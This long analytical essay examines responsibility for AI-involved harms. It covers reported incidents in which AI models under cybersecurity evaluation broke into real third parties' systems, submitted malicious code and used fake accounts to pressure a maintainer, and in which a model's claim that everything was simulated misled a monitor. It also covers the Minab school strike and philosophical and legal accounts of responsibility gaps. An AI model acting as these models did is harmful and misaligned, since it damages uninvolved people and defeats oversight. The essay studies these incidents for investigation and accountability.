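- **An early version of Claude Opus 4.6** accidentally made its own target unreachable. It tried to abandon the task, but a second configuration error had disabled the command for doing so. It later broke into a third party's machine.

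The open connection was a difference-maker in all four incidents, since no model could have reached a real system without it. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (July 2026) lists precautions that could have prevented them or made them less likely. Anthropic and Irregular could have checked every route to the internet beforehand, watched the runs live or read the logs more carefully. Either company could have prevented the break-ins alone, as the commander could in the one-operator case. Each model could also have prevented its own break-in by staying within the test.

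The July account described the incidents as closer to an operational failure than to a failure of the models. By September, Anthropic had changed its mind and thought the models had reasoned in a biased way and acted recklessly. It also regretted making strong claims about what the models believed based only on what they had written.

### What the replays changed

Early in its run, Mythos 5 wrote that if the internet were real, publishing the package would be a real attack and unacceptable. It then concluded that the internet was simulated. If this was an honest mistake, the false instruction explains much of what followed.

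To test this, Anthropic showed the evidence from the run, one piece at a time, to separate copies of the model. The copies judged that 79% of it came from real systems, but during the incident the model had clearly reached that conclusion at only about 1% of its steps. The researchers then restarted the run just before the model committed to its plan and added signs that the internet was real. In 88% of replays, up from 11%, the model wrote that its target might be real, but it still acted outside the test environment in about 45% of them, as before. Telling the model outright that the target was on the public internet stopped it from publishing the package by the original route, although in 22% of replays it looked for a simulated way to publish it.

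The model's doubts therefore made little difference to its actions unless they became certainty. But these replays changed only what the model saw partway through, so they do not show how it would have behaved if the testers had told it the truth at the start.

Opus 4.7 made a different mistake. It knew that the company was real but assumed it had permission to attack. Changing the record had these effects:

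| What the researchers added | Replays in which the model accessed or attacked the company's site |
|---|---|
| Nothing | 69% |
| A registration record showing an established business | 67% |
| A notice that access was not permitted | 23% |
| An instruction that access was prohibited | 0% |

More than half of the 69% involved only reading pages or user data. Permission clearly affected this model's behavior, so whoever wrote the instructions could probably have prevented the attack with one sentence.

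When the researchers restarted the research model from the point where it had decided to stop, it backed off within ten steps in only 5.5% of replays. The original decision had looked like good judgement, and the July account treated it as a hopeful sign. In another experiment, the researchers told the model that it could end an impossible task without penalty, and it gave up within four steps of losing its target in every replay. That option would therefore probably have prevented this break-in, and perhaps the one by the early Opus 4.6, which had been trying to leave.

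Some of the decisions that mattered may have come long before the tests. Anthropic trained two versions of Mythos 5, one of them on exercises that included impossible tasks, where only accepting failure was rewarded. It chose the other version because employees found it more usable and its safety results were only slightly worse. Anthropic now considers this a mistake. In simulated scenarios, a version trained with more of these exercises scored an average of 2.8 out of 10 for biased reasoning, compared with 4.1 for Mythos 5. This does not prove that the other version would have behaved well in the incident, but it is a reason to include the people who train a model, as well as the model, among those who could have prevented the harm.

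### When the testers allowed internet access

We can check how much the configuration error explains by looking at a test without one. In July 2026, the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) deliberately gave Mythos 5 internet access in a similar exercise. According to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026), the model took unauthorised actions that affected real people and organisations in 9 of 43 runs. In the worst case, described by AISI (2026), it submitted malicious code to a software project and created fake accounts to pressure the maintainer into accepting it. The maintainer, who had no part in the test, prevented the harm by refusing.

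Kumari reports in *Anthropic's Mythos 5 ignored risks, targeted real GitHub project in test* that when this run was restarted from one point, Mythos 5 began the attack in 83% of replays, while three other models did so in 0% to 13%. Replacing Mythos 5 with another model therefore reduced the rate of attack far more than rerunning Mythos 5 did. This means something about the model made the attack likely, and it was not just bad luck.

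The timing of a warning also mattered. Infobae's *Un modelo de Anthropic siguió un ciberataque contra una persona real* (2026) reports that a warning about real people, inserted before the attack, cut the rate from 83% to 13%. Once the attack was under way, the model stopped on its own in 2% of replays, and in 5% when researchers added explicit evidence that the developers were real. A supervisor who intervened late would probably have achieved little by giving the model more information, but could still have stopped the attack by cutting the connection.

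In OpenAI's case, disclosed the same month, the models escaped from a closed test environment through a previously unknown flaw and entered the systems of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. Nobody had left a connection open for them, so it is harder to say that a routine check would have prevented the break-in. Kumari also cites an incident involving Meta's Muse Spark as evidence of weak test environments and access controls.

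Newer Claude models do better in replays and simulations. According to XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026), AISI and Anthropic disagree about whether this is due to better training or to the models noticing that they are being tested. If the models are noticing the test, replacing the original model with a newer one in a replay makes the original look more decisive than it was, because the newer model might not have behaved as well in the real incident.

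### The school in Minab

On 28 February 2026, the first day of the US-Israeli war on Iran, two American missiles hit an elementary school in Minab, killing more than 150 people, including at least 123 children. The US military was using Maven, a Palantir system that combines intelligence from many sources and uses AI to help select targets. The Los Angeles Times' *Inside the U.S. 'kill chain' that destroyed an Iranian school* (2026), which draws on officials involved in the Pentagon's internal investigation, describes a long series of human failures, so the case seems to differ from the drone's despite the use of AI.

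The school stood on land that had belonged to a naval compound. Satellite images show that walls separated the two by 2017. An analyst noticed changes in 2019 but recorded them in a system that was not connected to the main targeting database. The site therefore entered Maven as a military facility and came out as a recommended target for the first day. Commanders wanted to hit more than 1,000 targets in 24 hours, and Maven cut the work on target lists from hours to minutes. The Defense Secretary had also dismantled most of the units that worked to prevent civilian deaths, and nobody from those units reviewed the site.

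Correcting the database entry would very probably have saved the children. An analyst, lawyer or commander might also have saved them by comparing the entry with a recent photograph. Several people could each have stopped the strike, but they all relied on the same wrong entry, so their checks could fail together.

It is harder to say whether Maven made a difference. Without it, officers working from the same database might have put the school on their list anyway. They might also have worked too slowly to reach it, or had time to notice the playground. The published accounts do not show which. Officials also say that some staff expected Maven to flag outdated information. Palantir replies that it is not responsible for the underlying data or for identifying deficiencies in it, and that there is no evidence that its software was at fault. Whether the lack of a warning counts as a failure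 depends on what Maven was supposed to do, and its users and Palantir understood this differently. Palantir has since added a feature that looks for such inconsistencies, which shows that a check was feasible but not that it would have caught this error.

Former military officials quoted in Military Times' *Deadly Iran school strike casts shadow over Pentagon's AI targeting push* (2026) blame humans rather than AI because people supplied the stale data. The New Indian Express' *How an AI-assisted 'Kill Chain' led to the Minab school strike* points out that the available reporting does not establish that an AI system independently decided to attack the school. The head of US Central Command has said that humans kept the final authority, but that is weak reassurance if officers had little time to do more than approve what the system recommended. Like Douer and Meyer's operators, they could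 then have made the final decision while contributing very little to it.

In a later experiment, the company Vals gave AI models satellite pictures of the site from 2024 and 2025 and asked them to identify military targets. IBTimes UK's *Anthropic's Claude Marked an Iranian School as a Military Target* reports that Claude Opus 5.5 marked the school in 69% of trials when told that the images were real. The experiment suggests that a second AI system, used as a check, might have repeated the error, but it does not show that any of these models contributed to the strike.

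United Nations investigators concluded that the US had failed to do everything feasible to verify the target, and that the failure "went beyond negligence". They could reach this conclusion without identifying the decisive component. About nine months after the strike, the Pentagon had still not published its own findings, according to ABNA's *How Did AI Fail Trump in His War Against Iran?*.

### Which agent failed, and when?

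Few failures get an investigation on this scale, so developers who run teams of AI agents need a quicker way to find out what went wrong. In *Which Agent Causes Task Failures and When?*, Zhang, Yin and colleagues (2025) tested whether a language model could do this by reading the log. Their benchmark, Who&When, contains 184 failures from 127 multi-agent systems working on questions that require skills such as searching the web. For each failure, experts recorded which agent was responsible and at which step it made the "decisive error".

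A mistake is decisive if replacing it with a correct action would have made the task succeed. In this test, everything before the mistake stays the same, and the later steps change "accordingly to ensure correctness". If several mistakes pass the test, the earliest one counts as decisive.

This is a but-for test with a generous assumption about the later steps. Suppose one agent makes a harmless slip at step 3 and another makes a fatal error at step 7. If correcting step 3 means that all later steps are correct too, the fatal error disappears and the harmless slip counts as decisive. The annotators probably did not apply the definition this literally, since their task was to find the agent primarily responsible. But the example shows that which step counts as decisive can depend on what we assume about the rest of the run.

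Zhang and colleagues tried three methods, in which a model read the whole log at once, read it step by step until it found an error, or repeatedly chose which half contained the error. The best accuracy was 53.5% for naming the agent that made the error and 14.2% for naming the step. On the one system that people had designed by hand, no method found the right step more than 8.77% of the time. The models tested, such as OpenAI's o1, are much weaker than today's.

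The task was hard for people as well. Three experts spent 84 hours on the annotations, or about 27 minutes per failure. They were unsure about 15% to 30% of their answers. When they voted on one another's uncertain cases, they still disagreed about some, and they discussed those until they all agreed. The benchmark therefore has one correct answer for each failure, but other answers may also have been reasonable. If two agents both made serious mistakes, experts can agree on everything that happened and still disagree about which mistake was worse. A model that picks the mistake the experts didn't choose gets no credit, even if a competent engineer would have picked it too.

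### Re-running one step

*Causal Agent Replay* (Shah, 2026) cites the 14% figure as a reason to run experiments instead of asking models to judge transcripts. Two other approaches appeared between that result and Shah's paper. AgenTracer replaces an agent's action with a correct one and uses the results to train a model that finds errors. Ma and colleagues combine Shapley values with causal relations inferred from existing logs. Shah's method has the same agent make its decision again.

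Suppose a customer's message to a support agent contains a planted instruction to issue a full refund. The agent looks up the order, decides to refund it, issues the refund and writes a polite confirmation. Issuing the refund is the harmful act, but the agent had already decided on it one step earlier. To find that step, the method works as follows:

1. Restore exactly what the agent had in front of it before a given step.
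2. Let the same model choose that step again, and then continue to the end.
3. Repeat this many times and record how often the outcome is bad.
4. Do the same for every other step and compare the results.

The comparison can mislead, because repeating an early step also repeats everything after it. In the one-operator case, suppose the commander would always launch. If the drone looked at the same column again, it would misclassify it 30% of the time, and it always bombs what it classifies as hostile. The results would be:

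| Step repeated | Wrongful strikes |
|---|---|
| Commander launches | 30% |
| Drone classifies the column | 30% |
| Drone releases the bombs | 100% |

The improvement comes entirely from the drone's second look, since the commander does the same thing every time, yet the launch seems to matter as much as the classification. Shah therefore selects the latest step that still has a clear effect and calls it the point of commitment. Here that is the classification, which seems right. Who&When instead selects the earliest decisive error, so the two methods can attribute the same failure to different steps.

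The method is also worse at detecting systematic flaws than occasional ones. If the drone misreads this kind of surrender every time, repeating the classification changes nothing, and no step appears to have any effect. To find such a flaw, an investigator has to change something. Shah's software can also force a different action, alter what the agent saw or its history, or let another model take over. In the replays of the AISI incident, changing the model made far more difference than letting Mythos 5 decide again.

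### When two steps fail together

Some failures need two mistakes. Shah tested the method on an artificial three-step process that fails only if the first two steps both go wrong. The published total implies that each mistake would recur 30% of the time if the step were repeated. The chance of failure then depends on which of the two mistakes we keep:

| Mistakes kept | Chance of failure |
|---|---|
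| Neither | 9% |
| Either one | 30% |
| Both | 100% |

Repeating the first step also repeats the second, which lowers the chance of failure from 100% to 9%, an effect of 91 percentage points. Repeating only the second step lowers it to 30%, an effect of 70 points. The two effects add up to 161 points, even though repeating both steps lowers the chance of failure by only 91. The second step is the point of commitment, although the two mistakes were equally necessary for the failure.

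For such cases, Shah uses Shapley values. Each of the two mistakes adds 21 points if we keep it first and 70 if we keep it second, so its share is the average, 45.5. The software estimated 44 and 45 points for the two mistakes and about zero for the irrelevant third step. In a separate test with a single pivotal step, the method identified that step.

In the two-launcher case, suppose the drone's error is fixed and each operator would launch half the time if asked again. The soldiers die in 75% of replays if we hold neither launch fixed, and in all of them if we hold at least one fixed. Each operator's share is therefore 12.5 percentage points. But if both operators would launch every time, their shares are zero. The shares measure how much the outcome depended on decisions that could easily have gone the other way. They would be a perverse measure of blame, because they would excuse operators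 who were certain to launch.

Shah validated the method on artificial processes because their true causes are known. That is a sensible first test, but it is not evidence that the method works on an agent that runs for 30 hours and takes 2,000 steps. Shah's demonstrations also use simulated tools, since nobody can undo a real refund and reissue it. Anthropic had a similar difficulty and used another Claude model to imitate the outside systems in its longer replays. Even a perfect record would not guarantee an exact replay, because models hosted on shared computers can give different answers to the same input.

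### What the records must contain

To restart an agent, investigators need its instructions, the descriptions of its tools, the full history of messages, and every action and result. Someone also has to look at the records. Two of the organisations that Claude broke into had noticed nothing before Anthropic contacted them. Anthropic's first search, of about 141,000 runs, missed the fourth incident, which was discovered only when the company assembled transcripts for METR, an independent evaluator that has agreed to investigate. Anthropic then searched about 481 million transcripts and found no other case as serious.

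A model's account of its reasons belongs in the record, but investigators should be able to separate it from what the model did. When Anthropic tested one of its monitoring systems on the Mythos 5 incident, the system flagged about 1% of the model's actions when it could see the model's written reasoning, and about 50% when it could not. The claim in that reasoning that everything was simulated had misled the monitor too.

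Logs of an agent's actions also leave out much of what people did. A replay can show that giving the agent a way to abandon the task would have prevented a break-in, but not who decided against including one or what they knew about the risk. To establish that, investigators need records of how people configured the test, which warnings they received and why they chose one version of the model over another. In Minab, the analyst's note about the school was in the wrong system, so it could not help the people choosing targets, but it now helps to show what the military could have known.

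Even when we can identify the decisive step, we still have to decide who should answer for it. In the refund example, the point of commitment is the agent's decision, but a customer planted the instruction and a company gave the agent the power to spend its money. Companies also don't wait for such findings before they take a position. Anthropic wrote that it was approaching the fixes "as if the responsibility were ours alone", although another company had built the test environment that contained the error. Palantir also fixed what it could after Minab, while denying that its software was at fault.

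## Who should answer for the harm if no one was in command?

The families of the soldiers killed in the two-launcher case might want an explanation, an apology, punishment or money. One person may owe them an explanation while another owes them money, and perhaps nobody deserves punishment. *Consent Chain Degradation in Embodied Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) notes that Santoni de Sio and Giulio Mecacci divide the responsibility gap into four; closing one of these gaps can leave the others open. There may be nobody to blame for a harm (a culpability gap), nobody who can explain it to the people affected (moral accountability) or to the public (public accountability), or nobody who accepts a duty to prevent it (active responsibility).

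### Answering without control

Kiener, in *AI and Responsibility*, thinks autonomous machines leave us with too many responsible people, not too few. He means responsible in the sense of answerable. On his account, a person is answerable for a harm if

1. the person caused it or contributed to causing it, and
2. the person already had an obligation to guard against that type of harm.

Neither condition requires control or fault. Kiener's model case, borrowed from the philosopher Bernard Williams, is a lorry driver who takes every care but runs over a child through bad luck. The driver would insult the parents if he told them that the death had nothing to do with him. Kiener explains this with an idea from the legal philosopher John Gardner. When we fail to do what we had reason to do, the reason remains and becomes a reason to do the next best thing. The driver had reason not to hit anyone,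 so the next best thing is to tell the parents what happened, assure them that he took care and acknowledge his part in it. If he did take care, saying so is enough to avoid blame.

Other philosophers, such as David Shoemaker, deny that the driver is answerable, because the accident does not reflect any judgment of his. They can still say that a decent driver would talk to the parents, but their view, unlike Kiener's, allows him to refuse when the parents ask. Most people would probably say that he may not refuse, which favours Kiener's view.

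The engineers, testers, regulators and users of an autonomous vehicle all have obligations to guard against accidents, and many of them may therefore have to answer for a single accident. Kiener also discusses overdetermination, as when an engineer's software and a user's settings operate at once and either alone would have made the car crash. He holds both people fully answerable, because a second cause excuses nobody. But suppose the user's settings caused the crash, and the engineer's faulty backup system would have caused it only if the settings had not. The engineer can then truthfully deny having caused it.

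Both operators launched in the two-launcher case, so both seem answerable. But this depends on the test of causation:

| Test | Answerable operators |
|---|---|
| But-for | neither |
| NESS | both |
| Halpern's modified definition | both |
| Halpern's modified definition, if the software reads operator 1's order first | operator 1 |

Kiener notices that the outcome in such cases does not depend on either party's action, but he discusses this only as something that might affect how strongly each is obliged to answer. The problem is bigger than that, because if causing a harm requires making a difference to it, neither operator meets his first condition, and the two who sent the drone are no longer among the many people answerable for the harm.

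The last row is hard to accept too, because only operator 1 would have to answer to the families. Kiener could reply that his conditions are sufficient for answerability, not necessary, so operator 2 may be answerable on other grounds. He mentions that even more parties would be answerable without the causal condition. Dropping that condition seems right here, at least for operator 2's willingness to send the drone, which needs explaining whichever order the software used.

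When many people are answerable, it is also impractical to question them all and unfair to single out a few. Kiener suggests that volunteering can help, since a person who accepts responsibility gives others permission to hold them answerable. Anthropic did something similar after its models' break-ins, when it approached the fixes as if it alone were responsible. Volunteering works only if the right people come forward, and an armed force might prefer to put forward a junior officer.

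Kiener replies that critics who say blame is still missing need to explain why we would want it once people answer honestly for what they did. Sparrow would answer, at least for war, that a court cannot prosecute a war crime if all anyone owes is an explanation.

### Responsibility through a close connection

In *Mind the Gap*, Goetze (2022) accepts that nobody may be to blame for what an autonomous system does, but argues that the computing professionals who made it must still take responsibility. Parents can be in a similar position. If a child at a family dinner angrily pours hot gravy into a cousin's lap, we expect the parents to apologise, check that the cousin is unhurt and help clean up, even though they did not pour it. Parents who only scolded the child, as a stranger at the next table might, would have misunderstood part of what it means to be a parent.

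Goetze calls this vicarious responsibility and traces it to "moral entanglement", a special connection between one agent and the behaviour of another. According to *From Model Performance to Claim* (2024), Goetze treats entanglement as a matter of degree. Parents are more strongly entangled with a toddler than citizens are with a state that does wrong, so they have a stronger duty to act. The account is also meant to cover credit, so professionals who accept praise for the good their systems do cannot deny any connection with the harm.

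In the two-launcher case, this means the drone's engineers should take responsibility for the deaths. The number of launch buttons does not matter, because it does not change the engineers' connection with the drone. Goetze is mainly concerned with people who develop systems, so it is less certain whether the operators should take responsibility too. Sending an armed drone on patrol seems to create a strong connection with what it does there, and a colleague's order does not weaken that connection. If so, both operators should also take responsibility.

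The comparison with parents is less helpful for large teams. A child usually has one or two parents, but thousands of people may have worked on a drone, and some may have written their code for a different product before it was reused in the drone. If each person is only slightly entangled, the families could receive many weak apologies, or none because everyone expects someone else to apologise. Someone in the organisation would have to speak for the rest and have the authority to make amends.

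### Is there anything special about AI?

Lauwaert and Oimann (2025), in *Moral Responsibility and Autonomous Technologies*, deny that a lack of control removes responsibility. In their example, which resembles the drunk driver in the tracing argument, a woman with epilepsy drives knowing she might have a seizure, has one and injures a cyclist. She is responsible because she freely chose to take the risk. They argue that a commander who deploys an autonomous weapon is in the same position, because civilian deaths are a foreseeable kind of accident even if nobody can predict when they will happen.

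They leave open the possibility of gaps in responsibility. If nobody could have foreseen the kind of harm that occurred, there may be nobody responsible for it.

They use "responsible" to mean a legitimate candidate for punishment, whether or not punishment follows. This makes their argument too broad. Every driver knows that driving can kill, so Williams's careful lorry driver would also be a candidate for punishment. The driver with epilepsy is different because most of us think she took an unreasonable risk. Before we treat the commander like her, we need to know whether a 2% chance of killing surrendering soldiers was unreasonable.

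Both operators in the two-launcher case knew the risk and chose to launch. Lauwaert and Oimann interpret causal involvement broadly, so they would presumably hold both responsible. They excuse a would-be assassin who is about to pull the trigger when someone else kills the king, but neither operator was too late to act.

They also argue that a responsibility gap would not always be a tragedy. We hold people responsible partly to prevent further harm, and a programmer can sometimes do that by fixing the system. We also do it to show that the victims matter, and a funeral can show that too. The point about prevention is fair, but relatives who ask why an army bombed people who were surrendering are unlikely to accept a funeral as an answer.

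Oimann and Tollon, in *Responsibility Gaps and Technology*, take no position on whether such gaps exist. They think the dispute repeats one that Peter Strawson started in 1962. Strawson argued that being responsible depends on our practices of holding one another responsible, which we express through "reactive attitudes" such as resentment and gratitude. Philosophers before him had generally assumed that we first establish whether people *are* responsible, by checking whether they have capacities such as free will, and only then decide whether to *hold* them responsible.

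Sparrow starts from capacities and finds a responsibility gap because nobody had enough control. Himmelreich also starts from capacities but finds no gap, because he thinks control over the risk is enough. Daniel Tigard and Mark Coeckelbergh start from our practices, which they think can adapt to AI. Oimann and Tollon found nobody who starts from practices and concludes that there is a gap.

One problem with the second approach is that practices can be mistaken. If most people began to blame small children, that would not make the children responsible. Nor does the blame from Carro and Lagnado's participants make the AI system responsible. Followers of Strawson reply that a reaction must be fitting, not just common. But to explain why it isn't fitting to resent a drone, they would probably have to mention what the drone can understand, which makes responsibility depend on capacities again.

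If we start from control, each of the two operators has the excuse that the other would have launched the drone anyway. If we start from resentment instead, we ask what attitude each showed towards the people the drone might kill. If launching was careless, the families can fittingly resent both operators, since one's carelessness does not reduce the other's.

### When nobody deserves the punishment people want

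Danaher, in *Robots, Law and the Retribution Gap*, argues that when autonomous robots do harm, people will want to punish someone but may find no one who deserves it, and that this gap will be hard to close through law. He cites evidence that people readily see events as the work of agents, punish wrongdoers even when doing so leaves them worse off, and base punishment more on blameworthiness than on deterrence. He thinks that someone deserves punishment only if they acted with intention, recklessness or gross negligence. Robots lack the mental capacities for these, and the makers of a robot that learns may not have acted in any of these ways.

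He concedes that a strict retributivist, who thinks people should be punished only because they deserve it, will not see a gap here, because nobody who deserves punishment is escaping it. But he worries that people still want someone punished when nobody deserves it, which may lead them to find a scapegoat.

People might instead blame the robot, as the hotel owner in the sitcom *Fawlty Towers* blames his car, thrashing it with a branch when it breaks down. Danaher cites a 2006 study by Kim and Hinds, who found that people blamed a delivery robot more if it was more autonomous and less if it explained what it was doing. He warns that manufacturers could exploit these tendencies by designing robots that attract the blame the manufacturers deserve.

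Kraaijeveld (2020), in *Debunking (the) Retribution (Gap)*, replies that we should not trust our retributive intuitions and cannot use them to justify blame. Even if this is right, people will still have these intuitions, so the danger of scapegoating remains.

Danaher sets military cases aside, but his reasoning applies to the two operators. If a 2% risk was acceptable, neither deserves punishment, however much the families want it. If launching was reckless, both were reckless and both deserve punishment. Punishing only the operator whose order the software happened to read first would be scapegoating.

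Danaher also considers holding the senior managers of robotics companies responsible for their robots, as military commanders can be held responsible for their troops. Announcing the rule in advance would give managers a reason to be careful and make it fairer to hold them responsible. He grants that this may work but sees pitfalls. In the two-launcher case, a rule like this would direct attention to whoever approved the procedure, if they knew about the rule at the time.

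*Consent Chain Degradation in Embodied Multi-Agent Systems* cites Danaher's more recent argument that responsibility gaps are sometimes desirable because they relieve people of tragic choices. Suppose a doctor has one ventilator and two patients who will die without it. Letting a machine choose might spare the doctor lasting guilt, although somebody still has to decide how the machine chooses. This is no reason to accept a gap in the two-launcher case. The drone did not face a tragic choice there, because sparing soldiers who had surrendered was the right thing to do.

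Peter Königs also thinks responsibility gaps exist but need not be a problem. *Accepting Moral Responsibility for the Actions of Autonomous Weapons Systems* objects that a gap is by definition something we should mind, so a gap that isn't a problem makes no more sense than a calamity that bothers nobody. Königs could avoid the objection by speaking of an absence of responsibility instead, but we would still have to ask whether someone owes the families something they have not received.

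### Choosing what "responsible" means

Himmelreich and Sebastian Köhler think the dispute is partly about what "responsibility" should mean, and that we should decide by asking why we need the concept, an approach philosophers call conceptual engineering. If we want the concept to make people careful, we should reject one that excuses both operators, since each would lose a reason for caution when a colleague was also willing to launch. But we might prefer a concept that excuses people more readily if we use it to determine whom to punish, so a single concept may not serve both purposes well.

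Veluwenkamp (2025), in *What responsibility gaps are and what they should be*, argues that the concept of a responsibility gap is defective and proposes replacing it with two others. In an epistemic responsibility gap, it is difficult to identify who is to blame, and in a control misalignment, control is wrongly distributed. The two-launcher case has little epistemic gap, because we know who launched the drone, but it has a serious control misalignment, because neither operator could stop the other from launching. The Minab strike also has an epistemic gap, because so many people handled the target before the missiles hit the school.

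These distinctions are useful, but an institution could choose whichever concept suits it. An armed force could describe every wrongful strike as a control misalignment and so treat the deaths as a design problem for which nobody had to apologise. Sparrow could also object that asking a better question about control does not answer his question about responsibility. Veluwenkamp would have to reply that Sparrow's question is confused, which is not obvious, because Da Silva's definition, which compares the responsibility we expect with the responsibility we can assign, seems clear enough.

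### Can the machine or the group answer?

List compares AI systems to group agents such as companies. Both can pursue goals and act on them without being human, and we already hold companies responsible. But a company contains people who can understand criticism and change its policies, while a drone has no one inside it who could do this. Even with companies, blaming the organization alone often leaves people unsatisfied. Danaher points out that after the 2008 financial crisis, the public wanted individual bankers punished, not just their banks.

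Goetze compares blaming a machine to the Persian king Xerxes having the sea whipped for bad weather. Engineers can retrain a model with a penalty for the harmful action, but Goetze thinks this is more like retraining a dangerous dog than like punishment. Retraining changes the machine's behaviour without treating it as someone who can understand that it did wrong.

Lauwaert and Oimann agree that something can be responsible only if our reactions can affect it, but they don't rule out that machines will one day qualify. They imagine a scientist replacing a person's neurons one by one with microchips that send the same signals. It would be rash to insist that the result could not feel pain. But feeling pain would not be enough to make it responsible, because dogs feel pain and we don't hold them morally responsible for knocking over a vase.

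The responsible party might instead be a group, such as the two operators together. *Causal Foundations of Collective Agency* (Jørgensen, Weichwald and Hammond, 2026) counts a group as a single agent if we can predict its behaviour by treating it as one agent with a goal. The test compares a detailed model containing all the members with a simpler model in which the group is a single agent. If we change something in the detailed model, such as the members' preferences, a matching change in the simpler model should produce the same result.

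One experiment simulated five countries whose 1,000 citizens voted on how much to pollute. It changed the citizens' preferences and compared the predictions of a simple model, which treated each country as an agent, with a baseline that assumed no change. The model's prediction error was 88.6% lower than the baseline's when each country used the median vote, but 9.3% higher when a randomly chosen citizen decided. So whether a group behaves like an agent can depend on how its members make decisions.

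The two operators are poor candidates for a collective agent, since they choose at the same moment without knowing what the other will do. They could have prevented the deaths as a coalition, but in game theory a coalition needs neither a shared goal nor a way of deciding together. Jørgensen and colleagues prove that, under certain technical conditions, a group is not an agent in any interesting sense if each member would behave the same way whatever changed around them. Two operators who would launch no matter what would be such a group. The armed force is a much better candidate, because it has goals and revises its procedures when they fail. Blaming it is also more useful, since its members can respond.

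But their account is about predicting behaviour, not moral responsibility. A school of fish escaping a predator might count as a collective agent, but nobody would hold it responsible for what it does. Likewise, even if a commander and a drone count as one agent, only the commander can explain or apologise for what they did together, so we still have to decide how much the commander should answer for.

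In *A Pragmatic View of AI Personhood*, Leibo, Vezhnevets and colleagues (2025) treat personhood as a bundle of rights and duties that societies can assign separately, without first settling what machines are really like. A court could then sanction an AI system that has no right to vote. Their precedent is maritime law, under which a court can arrest a ship and sell it to pay for the harm it caused, which helps when the owner is abroad or hidden behind shell companies. They imagine an AI agent that earns enough to pay for its own servers and causes harm years after its owner has died. If the agent were a legal person, a court could seize its money or halt its software.

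*Operational Agency* (Mukherjee and Chang, 2026) reviews the objections to treating an AI system as a legal person. An artificial person could shield the people who built and used it, and it may have nothing to pay with. The European Parliament once recommended exploring a status of "electronic persons" for the most sophisticated robots, but the European Commission did not adopt the idea. The comparison with ships also helps less when the machine is worth little, because a ship is valuable enough to bring its owner to court and an AI agent with an empty account is not.

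The drone in the two-launcher case has a known owner, the state whose armed force sent it, so it does not need to be made a person. Selling it would also give the families very little. Leibo and colleagues' proposal is more promising for the ownerless agents it mainly addresses, especially if the law requires those agents to keep funds in reserve.

### Who pays?

Under strict liability, a person who stores explosives or keeps livestock may have to pay for damage the explosives or animals cause, however careful that person was. Danaher thinks such rules could ensure that the victims of robots receive compensation, perhaps together with a public insurance fund or vicarious liability, which makes one party pay for what another did. None of these would satisfy a desire for retribution.

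Goetze objects that strict liability solves the wrong problem, because it leaves open whether the person who pays is to blame. This is a good reason not to infer guilt from a payment, but it doesn't justify delaying victims' compensation until the question of guilt is settled.

The European Union revised its Product Liability Directive in 2024 to cover software, including AI systems. The victim must show that a product was defective and caused the damage, but not that the manufacturer was careless. If technical complexity makes either point excessively difficult to prove, a court can presume a defect or a causal link that the victim has shown to be likely. As adopted, the directive gives member states until 9 December 2026 to write it into national law and applies to products placed on the market after that date, so the older rules still governed at the start of that month.

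A civilian version of the two-launcher case avoids the legal problems specific to war. Either of two dispatchers can launch a delivery drone. Both do, and a fault in the drone's obstacle detection makes it hit a pedestrian. The manufacturer is liable if the drone was defective. It doesn't matter that neither dispatcher made a difference, because the directive does not require anyone to choose between them. The pedestrian still has to establish a defect, and a drone that sometimes errs may be as safe as the public is entitled to expect. The manufacturer can also generally escape liability by proving that scientific knowledge at the time could not have revealed the defect. Matthias's unpredictable machines may therefore leave some victims without compensation, although a manufacturer that knew the error rate could hardly use this defence.

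Mukherjee and Chang want courts to find fault where it exists, not to do without it. They propose treating an AI system as if it had "operational agency", a legal fiction that is meant to reveal the human choices behind the system. A court would examine three features of the system as evidence about the people who built and used it:

| Feature of the system | Evidence about people's | What a court might find in the two-launcher case |
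|---|---|---|
| the goals its makers gave it | intent | The drone was to attack only legitimate targets, so nobody meant to kill prisoners |
| the predictions it makes | foresight | The drone estimated a 3% chance that the soldiers were surrendering |
| its safety features | care | Nobody could recall the drone after launch |

The court would then determine how the developers, the people who deployed the system and its users contributed to the harm, and divide liability among them. The table contains little evidence about either operator, but it raises questions about whoever allowed the drone to attack despite such doubts and whoever approved a launch that nobody could reverse.

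The second row is the weakest. Mukherjee and Chang argue that developers cannot call a harm unforeseeable if their own system could predict it, just as a drug company cannot ignore a side effect that appeared in its trials. But the company could read its trial results before selling the drug, while the drone made its estimate in flight, when nobody could see it. They also count what a model has learned from its training data as evidence of what its developers should have known. Training data drawn from much of the internet includes warnings about almost every kind of harm, so this could make nearly everything foreseeable. They leave the limits to the courts. A sensible limit would be to count a prediction against people only if they could have obtained it in time to act on it, for example by testing the drone on surrendering soldiers before anyone could launch it.
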